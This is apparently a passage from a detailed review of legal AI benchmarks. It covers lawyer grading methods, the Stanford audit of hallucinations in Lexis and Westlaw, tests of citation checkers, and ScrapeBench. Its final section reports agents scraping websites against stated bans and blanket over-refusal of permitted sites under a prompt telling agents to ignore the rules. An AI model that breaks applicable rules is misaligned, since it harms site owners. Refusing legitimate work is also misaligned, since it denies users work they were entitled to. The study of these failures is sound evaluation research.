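| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher-quality answer preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Pairwise comparison recovered the intended order much better and took less than half the time. Individual lawyers chose the better answer only 66.9% of the time, but the correlation reached 0.908 because their judgments were pooled. An average of 17 lawyers judged each combination of task and quality levels. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of preferring the better answer, the majority would prefer it about 93% of the time.

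However, the study does not establish which method made lawyers more consistent with one another, which is a separate question from whether they recovered the intended order. Two lawyers who compared the same two quality levels on the same task favored the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is almost exactly the agreement expected from two independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). The rubric scores had a reliability of 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. That figure can't be compared with the 55.3% agreement rate, because it comes from lawyers who scored the same text, while the pairwise rate comes mostly from lawyers who saw different versions. Only three pairwise judgments were of overlapping texts.

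Length is another problem. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that reversing the lengths reversed only the advantage from length, L, and left the advantage from everything else, Q, unchanged:

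- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

L is then 13.3 points and Q is 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original preference was associated with length. Some of that may reflect real quality, because a longer memo can cover more exceptions, and rewriting the weaker answers may have improved them. Still, lawyers who just picked the longer text would have reproduced the intended order almost perfectly.

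The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the differences the researchers created between answers. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality earned the same points. Nagl accepts the result as a challenge to rubrics but notes that nobody had validated these against graded answers. In a study of US law school exams that Nagl reviews, using the professor's rubric to compare answers in pairs worked no better than using it to score each answer separately.

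Pairwise comparison lets lawyers evaluate answers to a disputed question of law without anyone deciding in advance which conclusion is correct. A lawyer can compare the arguments in two memos even if the memos reach opposite conclusions. But the lawyer's preference doesn't show whether they chose the better argument or the conclusion they already believed, and the preferred memo may still be wrong about the law.

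### One item under four scoring rules

Suppose a benchmark asks whether an exam-proctoring system complies with the AI Act's article on human oversight. Of five experts, three answer "compliant" and two "non-compliant". The model being tested may give a plain answer or a probability of compliance. If a scoring rule needs a plain answer, any probability above 0.5 counts as "compliant". The table compares four ways of handling the item: using the majority answer as the key, accepting any expert's answer, scoring by squared distance from the 0.6 share of experts who answered "compliant", and excluding the item.

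| System's probability of compliance | Majority key | Any expert's answer | Squared distance (lower is better) | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | correct | correct | 0.16 | not scored |
| 0.6 | correct | correct | 0 | not scored |
| 0.4 | wrong | correct | 0.04 | not scored |
| 0 | wrong | correct | 0.36 | not scored |

A system that answers 0.4 fails under the majority key, and one that answers 1.0 passes. But 0.4 scores better under squared distance because it is closer to the actual split.

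A majority key rewards siding with the larger group and treats a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one. The result can easily depend on who is on the panel. If 60% of all qualified lawyers would say "compliant", a random panel of five would still have a majority for "non-compliant" 32% of the time.

A majority key can also influence which AI models other researchers use as graders. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 essays in the style of the Thai bar exam to three examiners and 26 language models. The grading rules for one question did not cover candidates who reach the right conclusion without citing the decisive section. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Agreement among the examiners, measured by alpha, was −0.34 for the five answers to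 that question and 0.75 for the other ten.

None of the models reproduced the third examiner's strict reading, and 22 of the 26 scored in or near the majority's range. The disagreement concerned only a few answers to one question, so it can't establish how models treat minority views in general. But it illustrates how a researcher who chooses the model that agrees best with a panel will tend to reject any model that shares the minority's reading, even if that reading is defensible.

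One scoring rule accepts any answer that at least one expert gave. On a yes/no question that divides the experts, both answers count as correct, so no system can fail. If 30% of a benchmark's questions are like this and a system answers 70% of the others correctly, its score is 79%. The rule works better when there are many possible labels, as with precedent treatment, because most of them still count as wrong. Even then, one careless expert can make a bad answer acceptable, and adding experts can add accepted answers but never remove them.

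Builders can reduce this problem by letting experts select every answer they consider reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. An expert forced to choose between "compliant" and "non-compliant" cannot report that both are defensible, so the 3–2 vote in the example would look the same whether all five experts thought so or none did. In an experiment on toxic online comments, the AI grader selected by standard validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. Nobody has repeated that experiment with legal questions.

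*Squared distance.* This rule rewards predicting how experts will divide. It is closely related to predicting the answer of one expert drawn at random from the panel. If the system's probability is f, and an expert's answer counts as 1 for "compliant" and 0 for "non-compliant", the average squared error over the five experts is:

(f − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4

The second term, 0.24, comes from the experts' disagreement, and the system cannot change it. The best forecast is therefore 0.6, and exaggerating confidence never helps. The experts' share is itself uncertain. If the true share among all lawyers is 0.6, a system that forecasts it perfectly will still have an average squared distance of 0.048 from the shares in random panels of five, so small differences between systems on a few items mean little.

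The share of experts who vote "compliant" also differs from how confident the experts are. If all five think compliance is 60% likely, all five may vote "compliant", and the share is 1.0. If three are certain of compliance and two are certain of a violation, the share is 0.6. Someone advising a company would treat these situations differently, but readers can distinguish them only if the benchmark collects probabilities, as Marino and colleagues did, and publishes each expert's rating.

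*Exclusion.* Removing disputed items rewards performance on settled questions only. That may suit a test of whether a system can read a statute, but the score gives no information about the questions on which people most often pay for legal advice. A small panel may also agree on a disputed item by luck, as in the French data, which would keep the item in the benchmark. If experts as a whole split 60/40 between two answers, a panel of two would be unanimous 52% of the time and a panel of five 9% of the time.

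### When a court decides the question

All four rules start from expert opinion, which can be wrong about the law. Suppose the EU's Court of Justice later decides that systems like the one in the example do not comply, so that the right probability of compliance, in hindsight, was 0. A system that had answered 0.6 scored perfectly against the experts but has a squared error of 0.36 against the judgment. A system that had answered 0.2 has a squared error of 0.16 against the experts but only 0.04 against the judgment.

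For Dworkin, the two dissenting experts may have been right, although a court can make mistakes too. Hart would say the question may have been open until the court chose, so neither group was wrong at the time. Either way, agreement with the experts did not measure how a court would decide, which is what a client would most want to know. Comparing experts' answers with court decisions under the AI Act will have to wait, since the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of the kinds in AIReg-Bench to December 2027, according to Nagl.

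Until then, a good lawyer asked about the proctoring system would explain that the point is unsettled, set out both readings and say which is stronger. None of the four rules gives credit for that explanation. A rubric could, if it awarded points for each argument and allowed more than one conclusion, as Nagl proposes for exams. A person would also need to review defensible answers that the rubric's author had not foreseen. Nagl found no study testing whether an automatic grader of legal answers gives proper credit to a defensible alternative.

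## Commercial legal research tools: scoring cited answers and running a public benchmark

Lexis and Westlaw, the two dominant legal research services in the United States, sell AI tools that answer a lawyer's question in prose and link to supporting cases and statutes. A test of these tools has to score both the answer and its citations, because mistakes in either can reach a court. According to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), more than 1,700 legal cases have involved facts, cases or laws that an AI system hallucinated, or made up. Vendors promised that retrieval-augmented generation would prevent such errors, and researchers at Stanford and Yale tested that promise in 2024.

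### The Stanford audit

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and AI-Assisted Research search cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The first version of the study left out AI-Assisted Research because, as the researchers noted at the time, Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access. They were able to test it in late May 2024.

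The researchers wrote or adapted 162 queries and took 40 more from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course. Of these 202 queries, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise; one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. The researchers registered all the queries before the test, so they could not choose them after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

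People graded every answer by hand. They decided whether it was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported its main claims. For the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, the grades would be:

| Answer | Source cited | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognized the right | Accurate |
| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, on police questioning | Hallucinated |
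| No | Any or none | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions. The new grades matched the original ones for 85.4% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
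| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% | 175 |

The hallucination rate is not enough to compare tools without the share of incomplete answers, since a tool that declined every question would never hallucinate. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer usable answers. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucinated share is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 45% for Westlaw and roughly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

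Westlaw's longer answers also gave it more chances to make a mistake, because one false statement was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly through its text, answers of Westlaw's length would contain at least one error about 26% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.17)^(350/219) = 0.26

On this rough estimate, length could explain about half of the gap between the two tools. The higher rate still matters to users, because a lawyer would have to find the extra errors.

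The audit also tested GPT-4, which hallucinated on 43% of the queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). GPT-4 had no search tool and was also told to avoid hedging unless absolutely necessary, so its higher rate doesn't show how much of the legal products' advantage came from their databases.

### How a real citation can fail

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question.

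A tool can cite a real case that does not support its claim. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. Another of the tool's answers included the claim that a court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected a defendant's argument that it was.

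A case can also support the proposition but come from the wrong jurisdiction. One query asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a group of four states with its own federal appeals court, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. A decision from another circuit might explicitly answer yes, but it would not bind courts in the Sixth. The audit's graders treated a source from an inappropriate jurisdiction as a failure. An answer relying on such a source would pass many computer science tests, which check only whether the answer matches the documents the search supplied.

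Overruled cases are harder to catch. In one answer, Lexis+ AI stated that police may make a limited search of a car if the driver cannot produce identification. It described a California case, *Arturo D.*, in which the court had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. A reviewer could check the citation in four steps:

1. *Lopez* is a real case, so a database lookup finds nothing wrong.
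2. It concerns searches of this kind, so the subject is right.
3. It deals with *Arturo D.*, so the link between the two cases is real.
4. It overturned *Arturo D.*, so the rule in the answer was no longer the law.

The tool found *Lopez*, the case a lawyer would need, but presented the old rule as if *Lopez* supported it. A retrieval benchmark would have given the tool credit for finding the case. A checker that compares wording might make the same mistake as the tool, since a court usually has to describe a rule to reject it.

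### A 33% error rate and a 10% error rate

After the audit found hallucinations in 33% of Westlaw's answers, Thomson Reuters responded by publishing an internal error rate of 10%. This was the first such figure the company had published, according to *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho worked on both that paper and the audit.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With 202 queries, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 40% for the audit's result. But a different mix of questions could explain it. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of the questions are hard, its error rate is 33%:

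0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 5% = 33%

If only one question in seven is hard, the same tool has an error rate of 10%. The company might also have counted errors differently. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, which would exclude the *Robers* error.

Readers can inspect the audit's queries but not the company's, so they cannot tell which explanation is right. The audit's figure also can't be used to predict a law firm's results, because nobody has shown that the audit's mix of queries matches the firm's work. Trick questions do not seem to have caused the high rate, since accuracy was highest on the queries with a false premise. But the grading was more lenient on those queries, because a tool that declined to answer got credit if it mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

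Guha and colleagues give a second example of an accuracy figure that means little unless readers know the test questions. Paxton AI, a legal AI company, announced that its tool for classifying how one case treats another was more than 94% accurate on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark." But the test data only required the tool to recognize whether one case explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that count words and ignore their order do this almost perfectly, because judges tend to use the same few words when they overrule a decision. Even commercial citators often disagree with one another on the full range of treatments.

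### Later tests

The audit's figures describe products from early 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers appear to have tested older versions. LexisNexis had released a second-generation tool before the first version of the study appeared.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. All four products scored within four points of one another and matched or beat the lawyers on accuracy, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). ChatGPT's result suggests that a general product can now compete with specialized ones on such questions.

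The study doesn't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all missing from the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. The 2026 LaborBench test included Lexis and Westlaw, but only on fifty-state surveys.

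### Testing citation checkers with corrupted citations

Grading by hand is slow, so researchers would like language models to check citations. To test whether they can, Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted them in three ways:

- **Easy:** replacing the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- **Medium:** replacing it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion.
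- **Hard:** keeping the case but changing the page number.

A model received the paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page, and decided whether the source supported the claim. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easy corruptions. On the hard ones, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table shows results for five configurations on court opinions, including a second run with instructions to check the specific page and any quoted words.

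| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter instructions | Valid citations flagged, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.3% | 7.7% | 62.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

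In 13 of the 14 configurations, the stricter instructions raised the share of wrong pages caught by more than the share of valid citations flagged. This result is somewhat better than Verma's conclusion that the instructions made the models more skeptical but not more selective.

False alarms are still a problem, because most citations in a real document are probably valid. If 5 of a document's 100 citations pointed to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with the original instructions, at the same rates, would give a lawyer about 15 warnings, only three of them correct, and would miss two errors.

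Many of the misses were basic. One passage quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", and the corrupted citation pointed to a page about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly made the point. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page in a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so an ordinary text search could have caught most of those errors.

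A researcher who corrupts citations knows which ones are wrong without paying lawyers to label them, and the surrounding text stays the same. When Verma had a language model rewrite the passages instead, the model often altered unrelated claims.

But some corrupted citations may still support their claims by chance. Three legal analysts labeled 23 citations from each collection, and their labels matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Verma describes these figures as agreement that the corrupted citations were bad, but they also cover the untouched citations, so they don't show how often a corrupted citation still supported its claim. Such cases would make the models look worse than they are, though they are unlikely to account for most of the misses.

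The corruptions also differ from the errors that worry lawyers most. If the right passage is seven pages away, the case still supports the claim, and a lawyer can find the passage. The main test doesn't cover overruled decisions or decisions that don't bind the court, so a model could do well on it and still accept the *Arturo D.* answer. Verma also replaced citations with cases that the original source had distinguished or criticized. Models caught at least two-thirds of these errors. The results point against Verma's suggestion that such errors may be even harder to detect, although each set had fewer than 40 examples.

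### How 84% agreement can give a kappa of 0.379

Because a single model may be an unreliable judge, researchers can use several and check whether they agree. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* while developing reward models, which score answers and can help train other models. They gave four language models the 100 questions from Legal RAG Bench with ten passages for each, sometimes with the supporting passage removed. Four other models judged the answers. For faithfulness, they labeled each attempted answer as fully supported by the passages, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted.

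Any two judges gave the same faithfulness label 84.3% of the time on average, almost the same rate as the human graders in the Stanford audit. Yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.379. This measure is for more than two judges and corrects for chance agreement in much the same way as Cohen's kappa.

| Judgment | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford audit, human graders | 85.4% | about 37% | 0.77 |
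| Faithfulness, model judges | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Correctness, model judges | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |

The difference comes from how often the judges used each label. They labeled 86% of the answers "fully supported". Two judges who used that label at random 86% of the time would both choose it for 74% of the answers (0.86 × 0.86), and the other labels bring the expected agreement to 74.7%. This leaves 25.3 points in which the judges could do better than chance, and they gained 9.6:

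κ = (0.843 − 0.747) ÷ (1 − 0.747) = 0.379

In the audit, the grades were spread more evenly over three categories, so chance agreement was much lower.

The large share of "fully supported" labels, to which Franzone and colleagues attribute the low kappa, explains only part of it. Chance agreement was just as high for correctness, where kappa was 0.771, so the judges really did disagree more about faithfulness. The published figures imply that when one judge found an answer less than fully supported, a second judge gave it the same label at most 44% of the time. The judges therefore agreed mostly about good answers, rather than the bad ones that a citation checker mainly needs to find.

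The researchers also checked whether using different judges would change which of two answers the reward model should prefer. About 92% of the preferences stayed the same, and 1% reversed. But 78% of the preferences depended on whether a model had attempted an answer or declined, which the judges could tell almost perfectly. Only 14% depended on faithfulness, so the result is weak evidence of how reliable the faithfulness judgments were.

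Kappa can also be low when nearly all the labels in a sample are the same. In Verma's study, the three analysts all agreed on eight of the ten citations from briefs that they all labeled, but kappa was −0.07. These figures imply that 28 of their 30 labels were the same and that the other two were on different citations. Verma prefers another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.85. If the sample contained almost no bad citations, neither statistic can measure whether the analysts would agree on them.

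No lawyers checked the model judges' labels in the reward model study. Models may also agree because they share a weakness, such as accepting any source on the right subject. Legal RAG Bench used GPT-5.2 to judge whether passages supported an answer, and Verma's results for related models suggest that such a judge may be too lenient. A better test would have lawyers review a sample with many suspected errors, then report how many of the confirmed errors each model catches.

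### Six choices in designing a benchmark

Guha and colleagues argue that legal AI needs public benchmarks and identify six choices that shape the results. The Stanford audit illustrates each one:

| Choice | In the Stanford audit | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering open-ended questions on US law | A test of contract drafting could favor other tools |
| Questions | 202 queries, over a third on jurisdiction or recent changes | Easier questions would lower the error rate |
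| Testing procedure | Researchers pasted each query into the product's chat window | Running each query several times and keeping the best answer would raise scores |
| Measurements | Share of answers that were accurate, incomplete or hallucinated | Scoring each claim separately would penalize long answers less |
| Systems | Three legal products and GPT-4 | Newer versions or smaller vendors could change the ranking |
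| Openness | Researchers released the queries | Secret queries would be harder to train on but also harder to check |

Small procedural changes can reverse a ranking. Google reported that Gemini had beaten GPT-4 on a general knowledge test, but it had used a nonstandard prompting method. GPT-4 did better when both models were tested under the same conditions. An average can also hide failures on the cases that matter most. Guha and colleagues cite a medical model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays that scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients who had not yet been treated. A legal research tool with a good overall score could likewise be poor at housing law.

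Benchmark scores can also mislead when vendors choose which results are published. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a vendor tests ten versions that each answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. If each takes a separate 200-question test, the best will score about 84% by luck. Published scores also overstate how well the market as a whole performs if vendors can withdraw after seeing their results, as at least one did from the Vals study. Organizers could prevent this by requiring vendors to agree before the test that their results will be published.

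### Open questions and gaming

Publishing the questions and answers lets outsiders find mistakes. It also risks contamination, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Organizers then need new questions, which are expensive in law because lawyers must write them and usually grade the answers too. The law also varies by place and changes over time, so a full test of eviction advice in the United States could need different answers for every county and every year.

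Keeping the questions secret protects them for longer but makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find. If LaborBench's organizers had kept its key secret and not reviewed it themselves, the lawyers' omissions would have counted as errors by the STARA tool. Vendors could not appeal labels, as teams did in the TREC Legal Track, if they had never seen them.

Guha and colleagues describe compromises, such as publishing some of the tasks or a small representative sample. Organizers could also keep the questions secret during a test, then release them and allow appeals before finalizing the scores. They would need new questions for the next round.

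### Three ways to run a benchmark

No single group is well placed to make all six choices. Vendors have money and technical skill but want to sell their products. Law firms know what lawyers ask, but a firm that finds the best tool has an incentive not to tell competitors. Academics are more independent, but they may lack access to the products, and journals reward new benchmarks more than repeat tests. Governments have a duty to the public but often lack AI expertise. Guha and colleagues therefore match three models to the resources available.

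*Government testing.* A single independent institution with a large budget could choose the tasks, test many products and repeat the work every year. The US agency NIST, which organizes TREC, has evaluated facial recognition in this way since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and NIST tests them on private data, which makes the results hard to game. A legal version would need both AI specialists and lawyers who know state law. Recent government cuts have reduced NIST's capacity, but a well-funded nonprofit could do the same work.

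An organizer with less money could form an industry consortium to divide the work. Public bodies would choose the tasks, academics would design the tests, law firms would provide funding and lawyers, and vendors would give technical support. The TREC Legal Track is one model. Another is MLPerf, in which companies and academics jointly measure the speed of machine learning hardware. Large firms might steer the tests toward their own kind of work, and might want to see the results before anyone else.

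A small academic grant could pay for a narrow test of a few systems. Guha and colleagues would prioritize tools used by people who cannot afford a lawyer, such as chatbots that answer questions about bankruptcy, housing or child custody. Large law firms can run their own trials before they buy a product, but a tenant facing eviction has no practical way to check a chatbot's error rate.

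## ScrapeBench: whether agents that find a rule follow it

An agent may find a rule and still break it, and a retrieval benchmark would not record the violation. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that most legal benchmarks measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks. Few measure whether agents comply with the law while doing other work. Even AIReg-Bench, where experts rated documents for compliance with the EU AI Act, tested how models judge those documents, not whether the models themselves follow the law.

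Kolt and colleagues survey "legal alignment", a field that uses law to guide how AI systems behave. Developers could make systems comply with legal rules, use methods of legal interpretation to apply vague instructions such as "uphold fairness", or borrow legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. The main argument is legitimacy, because legislatures and courts make law through public processes, while AI companies mostly write their own specifications for their models. Under the first approach, an agent would follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing, even if the law does not apply to the agent itself.

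O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse to act illegally for the people they serve. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but an agent designed only to be loyal might carry it out. Suing afterwards is a weak safeguard because immunity rules often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues think the goal is realistic partly because models can already search for laws and reason about them. Either proposal needs a way to measure compliance.

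### Six agents and 1,895 websites

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tests whether agents respect websites' bans on scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A site can state a ban in its terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors may access.

1. The researchers collected both documents for 1,895 popular English-language websites.
2. GPT-5.2 labeled the terms, and a simple program labeled the robots.txt files. If either document banned scraping, the site counted as prohibited. This gave 1,626 prohibited sites and 269 others.
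3. Six agents received a request to scrape each site's landing page. Each had one tool, which fetched a web page, and could use it up to five times.
4. GPT-5.2 read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had fetched any page other than the terms or robots.txt.

The label and the agent's action together determine the outcome:

| | Site prohibits scraping | Site does not prohibit scraping |
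|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches a content page | Violation | Permissible |
| Agent does not | Compliance | Over-refusal |

The compliance rate is the share of prohibited sites that an agent does not scrape. The over-refusal rate is the share of non-prohibited sites that it declines to scrape. A single visit to the landing page counts as scraping, so an agent that opens a prohibited site's landing page to look for a link to the terms has already committed a violation.

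Each agent received eight versions of the request. The simplest mentioned no rules. Others told the agent to comply, linked to the two documents, included their text or added a legal warning. The last told the agent to ignore the rules.

### Opening the rules and obeying them

With the plain request, five of the six agents almost never complied, and Grok 4.20 complied on 11% of prohibited sites. Links to the rules made the agents look at them but increased compliance much less. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt in 100% of these trials and the terms in 82.8%. It complied in 14.2%, so in at least 68.6% of trials it opened the terms and scraped the site anyway.

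The table shows compliance rates on the prohibited sites.

| Agent | Links to the rules | Rules pasted in | Rules pasted in, with legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 75.2% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 73.9% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 59.7% or less | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
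| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% or less | 62.7% | 9.5% |

Pasting the rules into the prompt serves as an oracle condition because the agent no longer has to find them. GPT-5.2 fell 85.8 points short of perfect compliance without the pasted rules and 26.1 points short with them. Adding an instruction to comply made little difference for Claude, which complied in 83.6% of trials with the rules alone and 82.4% with the instruction added. Qwen3 Max is the clearest example of an agent that had the rules and didn't follow them, as it scraped 97% of the prohibited sites with the bans in its prompt.

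### How much of the rules the agents saw

An agent that opened the terms may not have seen the ban, because the fetching tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page. Terms of service are often long, and the start of a web page's code may contain little of the visible text. The pasted terms could run to 100,000 characters, so the two conditions differ in how much of the terms the agent received as well as in who fetched them.

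Some of the supplied links to the terms also led to the wrong page. Imperial and colleagues print four runs by Claude in which the link led to a license for stock photos, a Microsoft page about recycling, a page about congressional hearings and a privacy notice. In the Microsoft case, Claude reported that the page was not the terms of use, found that robots.txt allowed access to the landing page, and fetched the landing page. The benchmark recorded a violation. The benchmark's record also overstates how often agents read the terms, because it counts a page as terms if its address contains a word such as "legal", as the recycling page's did.

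Claude was more careful with the car rental company Budget. After the link failed, it found the address of the terms itself, but the page needed a browser to display its text. Claude declined to scrape the site because it could not confirm that the terms allowed it. According to the benchmark's label, Budget's terms did not prohibit scraping, so this counted as over-refusal, though a cautious lawyer might have given the same answer.

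These problems weaken the claim that agents find rules and then ignore them. They don't justify scraping, since the tool marked shortened pages as incomplete and an agent could have stopped there. A fairer test would give the agent links to pages it can read in full. If compliance then rose to the level reached with pasted text, most of the gap would have come from the tool.

### Misreading or disregard

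Imperial and colleagues attribute most violations to agents misinterpreting the terms. They sampled 1,260 violations and had GPT-5.4-Mini classify the agents' stated reasons. In 69.7% of these reasons, the agent disregarded the terms and said that robots.txt allowed scraping. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as permission. Together these make up about 88% of the stated reasons. The agent dismissed the terms as not legally binding in under 1%.

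Agents stated a reason in only 535 of the violations, or 42.5%. The two main reasons account for about 37% of the whole sample, and a clear misreading of the terms for about 8%. The largest category, in which agents check robots.txt and ignore the terms, is hard to call misinterpretation, because an agent may not know that both documents matter or may have stopped looking once it found permission. A stated reason also may not be the real cause, and no lawyer checked the classification.

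The labels also show that neglect of the terms cannot explain all of GPT-5.2's violations. Robots.txt bans scraping on 602 of the 1,626 prohibited sites, and only the terms ban it on the other 1,024. An agent that always obeyed robots.txt and never considered the terms would therefore comply on 37% of the prohibited sites. GPT-5.2 always opened robots.txt when it had the link, but it complied on only about 231 sites, so it must have scraped at least about 371 of the 602 sites where robots.txt banned scraping.

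A narrow reading of robots.txt might explain some of these violations. The benchmark treats a file as a ban if it shuts out all automated visitors or if it names an AI crawler such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. GPT-5.2 used a tool that identified itself to websites as AcademicResearchBot, so a file that banned only ClaudeBot arguably covered neither the model nor the tool. Separate results for files that ban all automated visitors would show how often GPT-5.2 disobeyed a rule that plainly applied.

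### Compliance by refusing everything

Claude's compliance with the rules was 99.7% when it was told to ignore them, but it also refused 98.5% of the time on sites that didn't prohibit scraping. Imperial and colleagues examined its answers and found blanket refusals, with no attempt to work out what each site allowed. The instruction to ignore the terms apparently triggered the refusals by itself.

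The compliance rate minus the over-refusal rate measures how well an agent distinguishes between the two kinds of site. An agent that always refuses or always scrapes scores 0, and a perfect agent scores 100.

| | Compliance | Over-refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply but given no text | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
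| Gemini, told to comply but given no text | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Gemini, told to ignore the rules | 41.6% | 27.7% | 13.9 |
| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, links to the rules | 57.3% | 42.8% | 14.5 |
| People, links and legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

When Claude and Gemini had the text, their refusals followed the rules' content and did not just reflect greater caution. This is good evidence of norm adherence in that condition.

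Imperial and colleagues conclude that telling agents to ignore the rules reduces compliance for most of them. This is true in comparison with the legal warning. With the plain request, however, five agents almost never complied. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 complied more often when told to ignore the rules than when given the plain request, perhaps because even a dismissive mention of the terms reminds an agent that they exist.

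### People given the same choice

The human baseline had 180 participants, 30 for each combination of three requests and two kinds of site. For each of 15 websites, participants pressed one of two buttons to choose whether to scrape it. The "scrape" button only displayed a saved copy of the page.

People complied about as often as agents, as the paper's summary states, but only when the request included a legal warning. With the plain request, people declined to scrape 48.9% of prohibited sites, far more than any agent did. They also declined 38.9% of permitted sites, so most of their compliance seems to reflect general caution.

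The set-up may have encouraged that caution. Participants saw "do not scrape" as one of two equal options and lost nothing by choosing it, while the agents were told to do a job. Participants could also visit a website before deciding, which would have counted as a violation for an agent. The agents had the full rules in their prompt, while participants had buttons that opened them.

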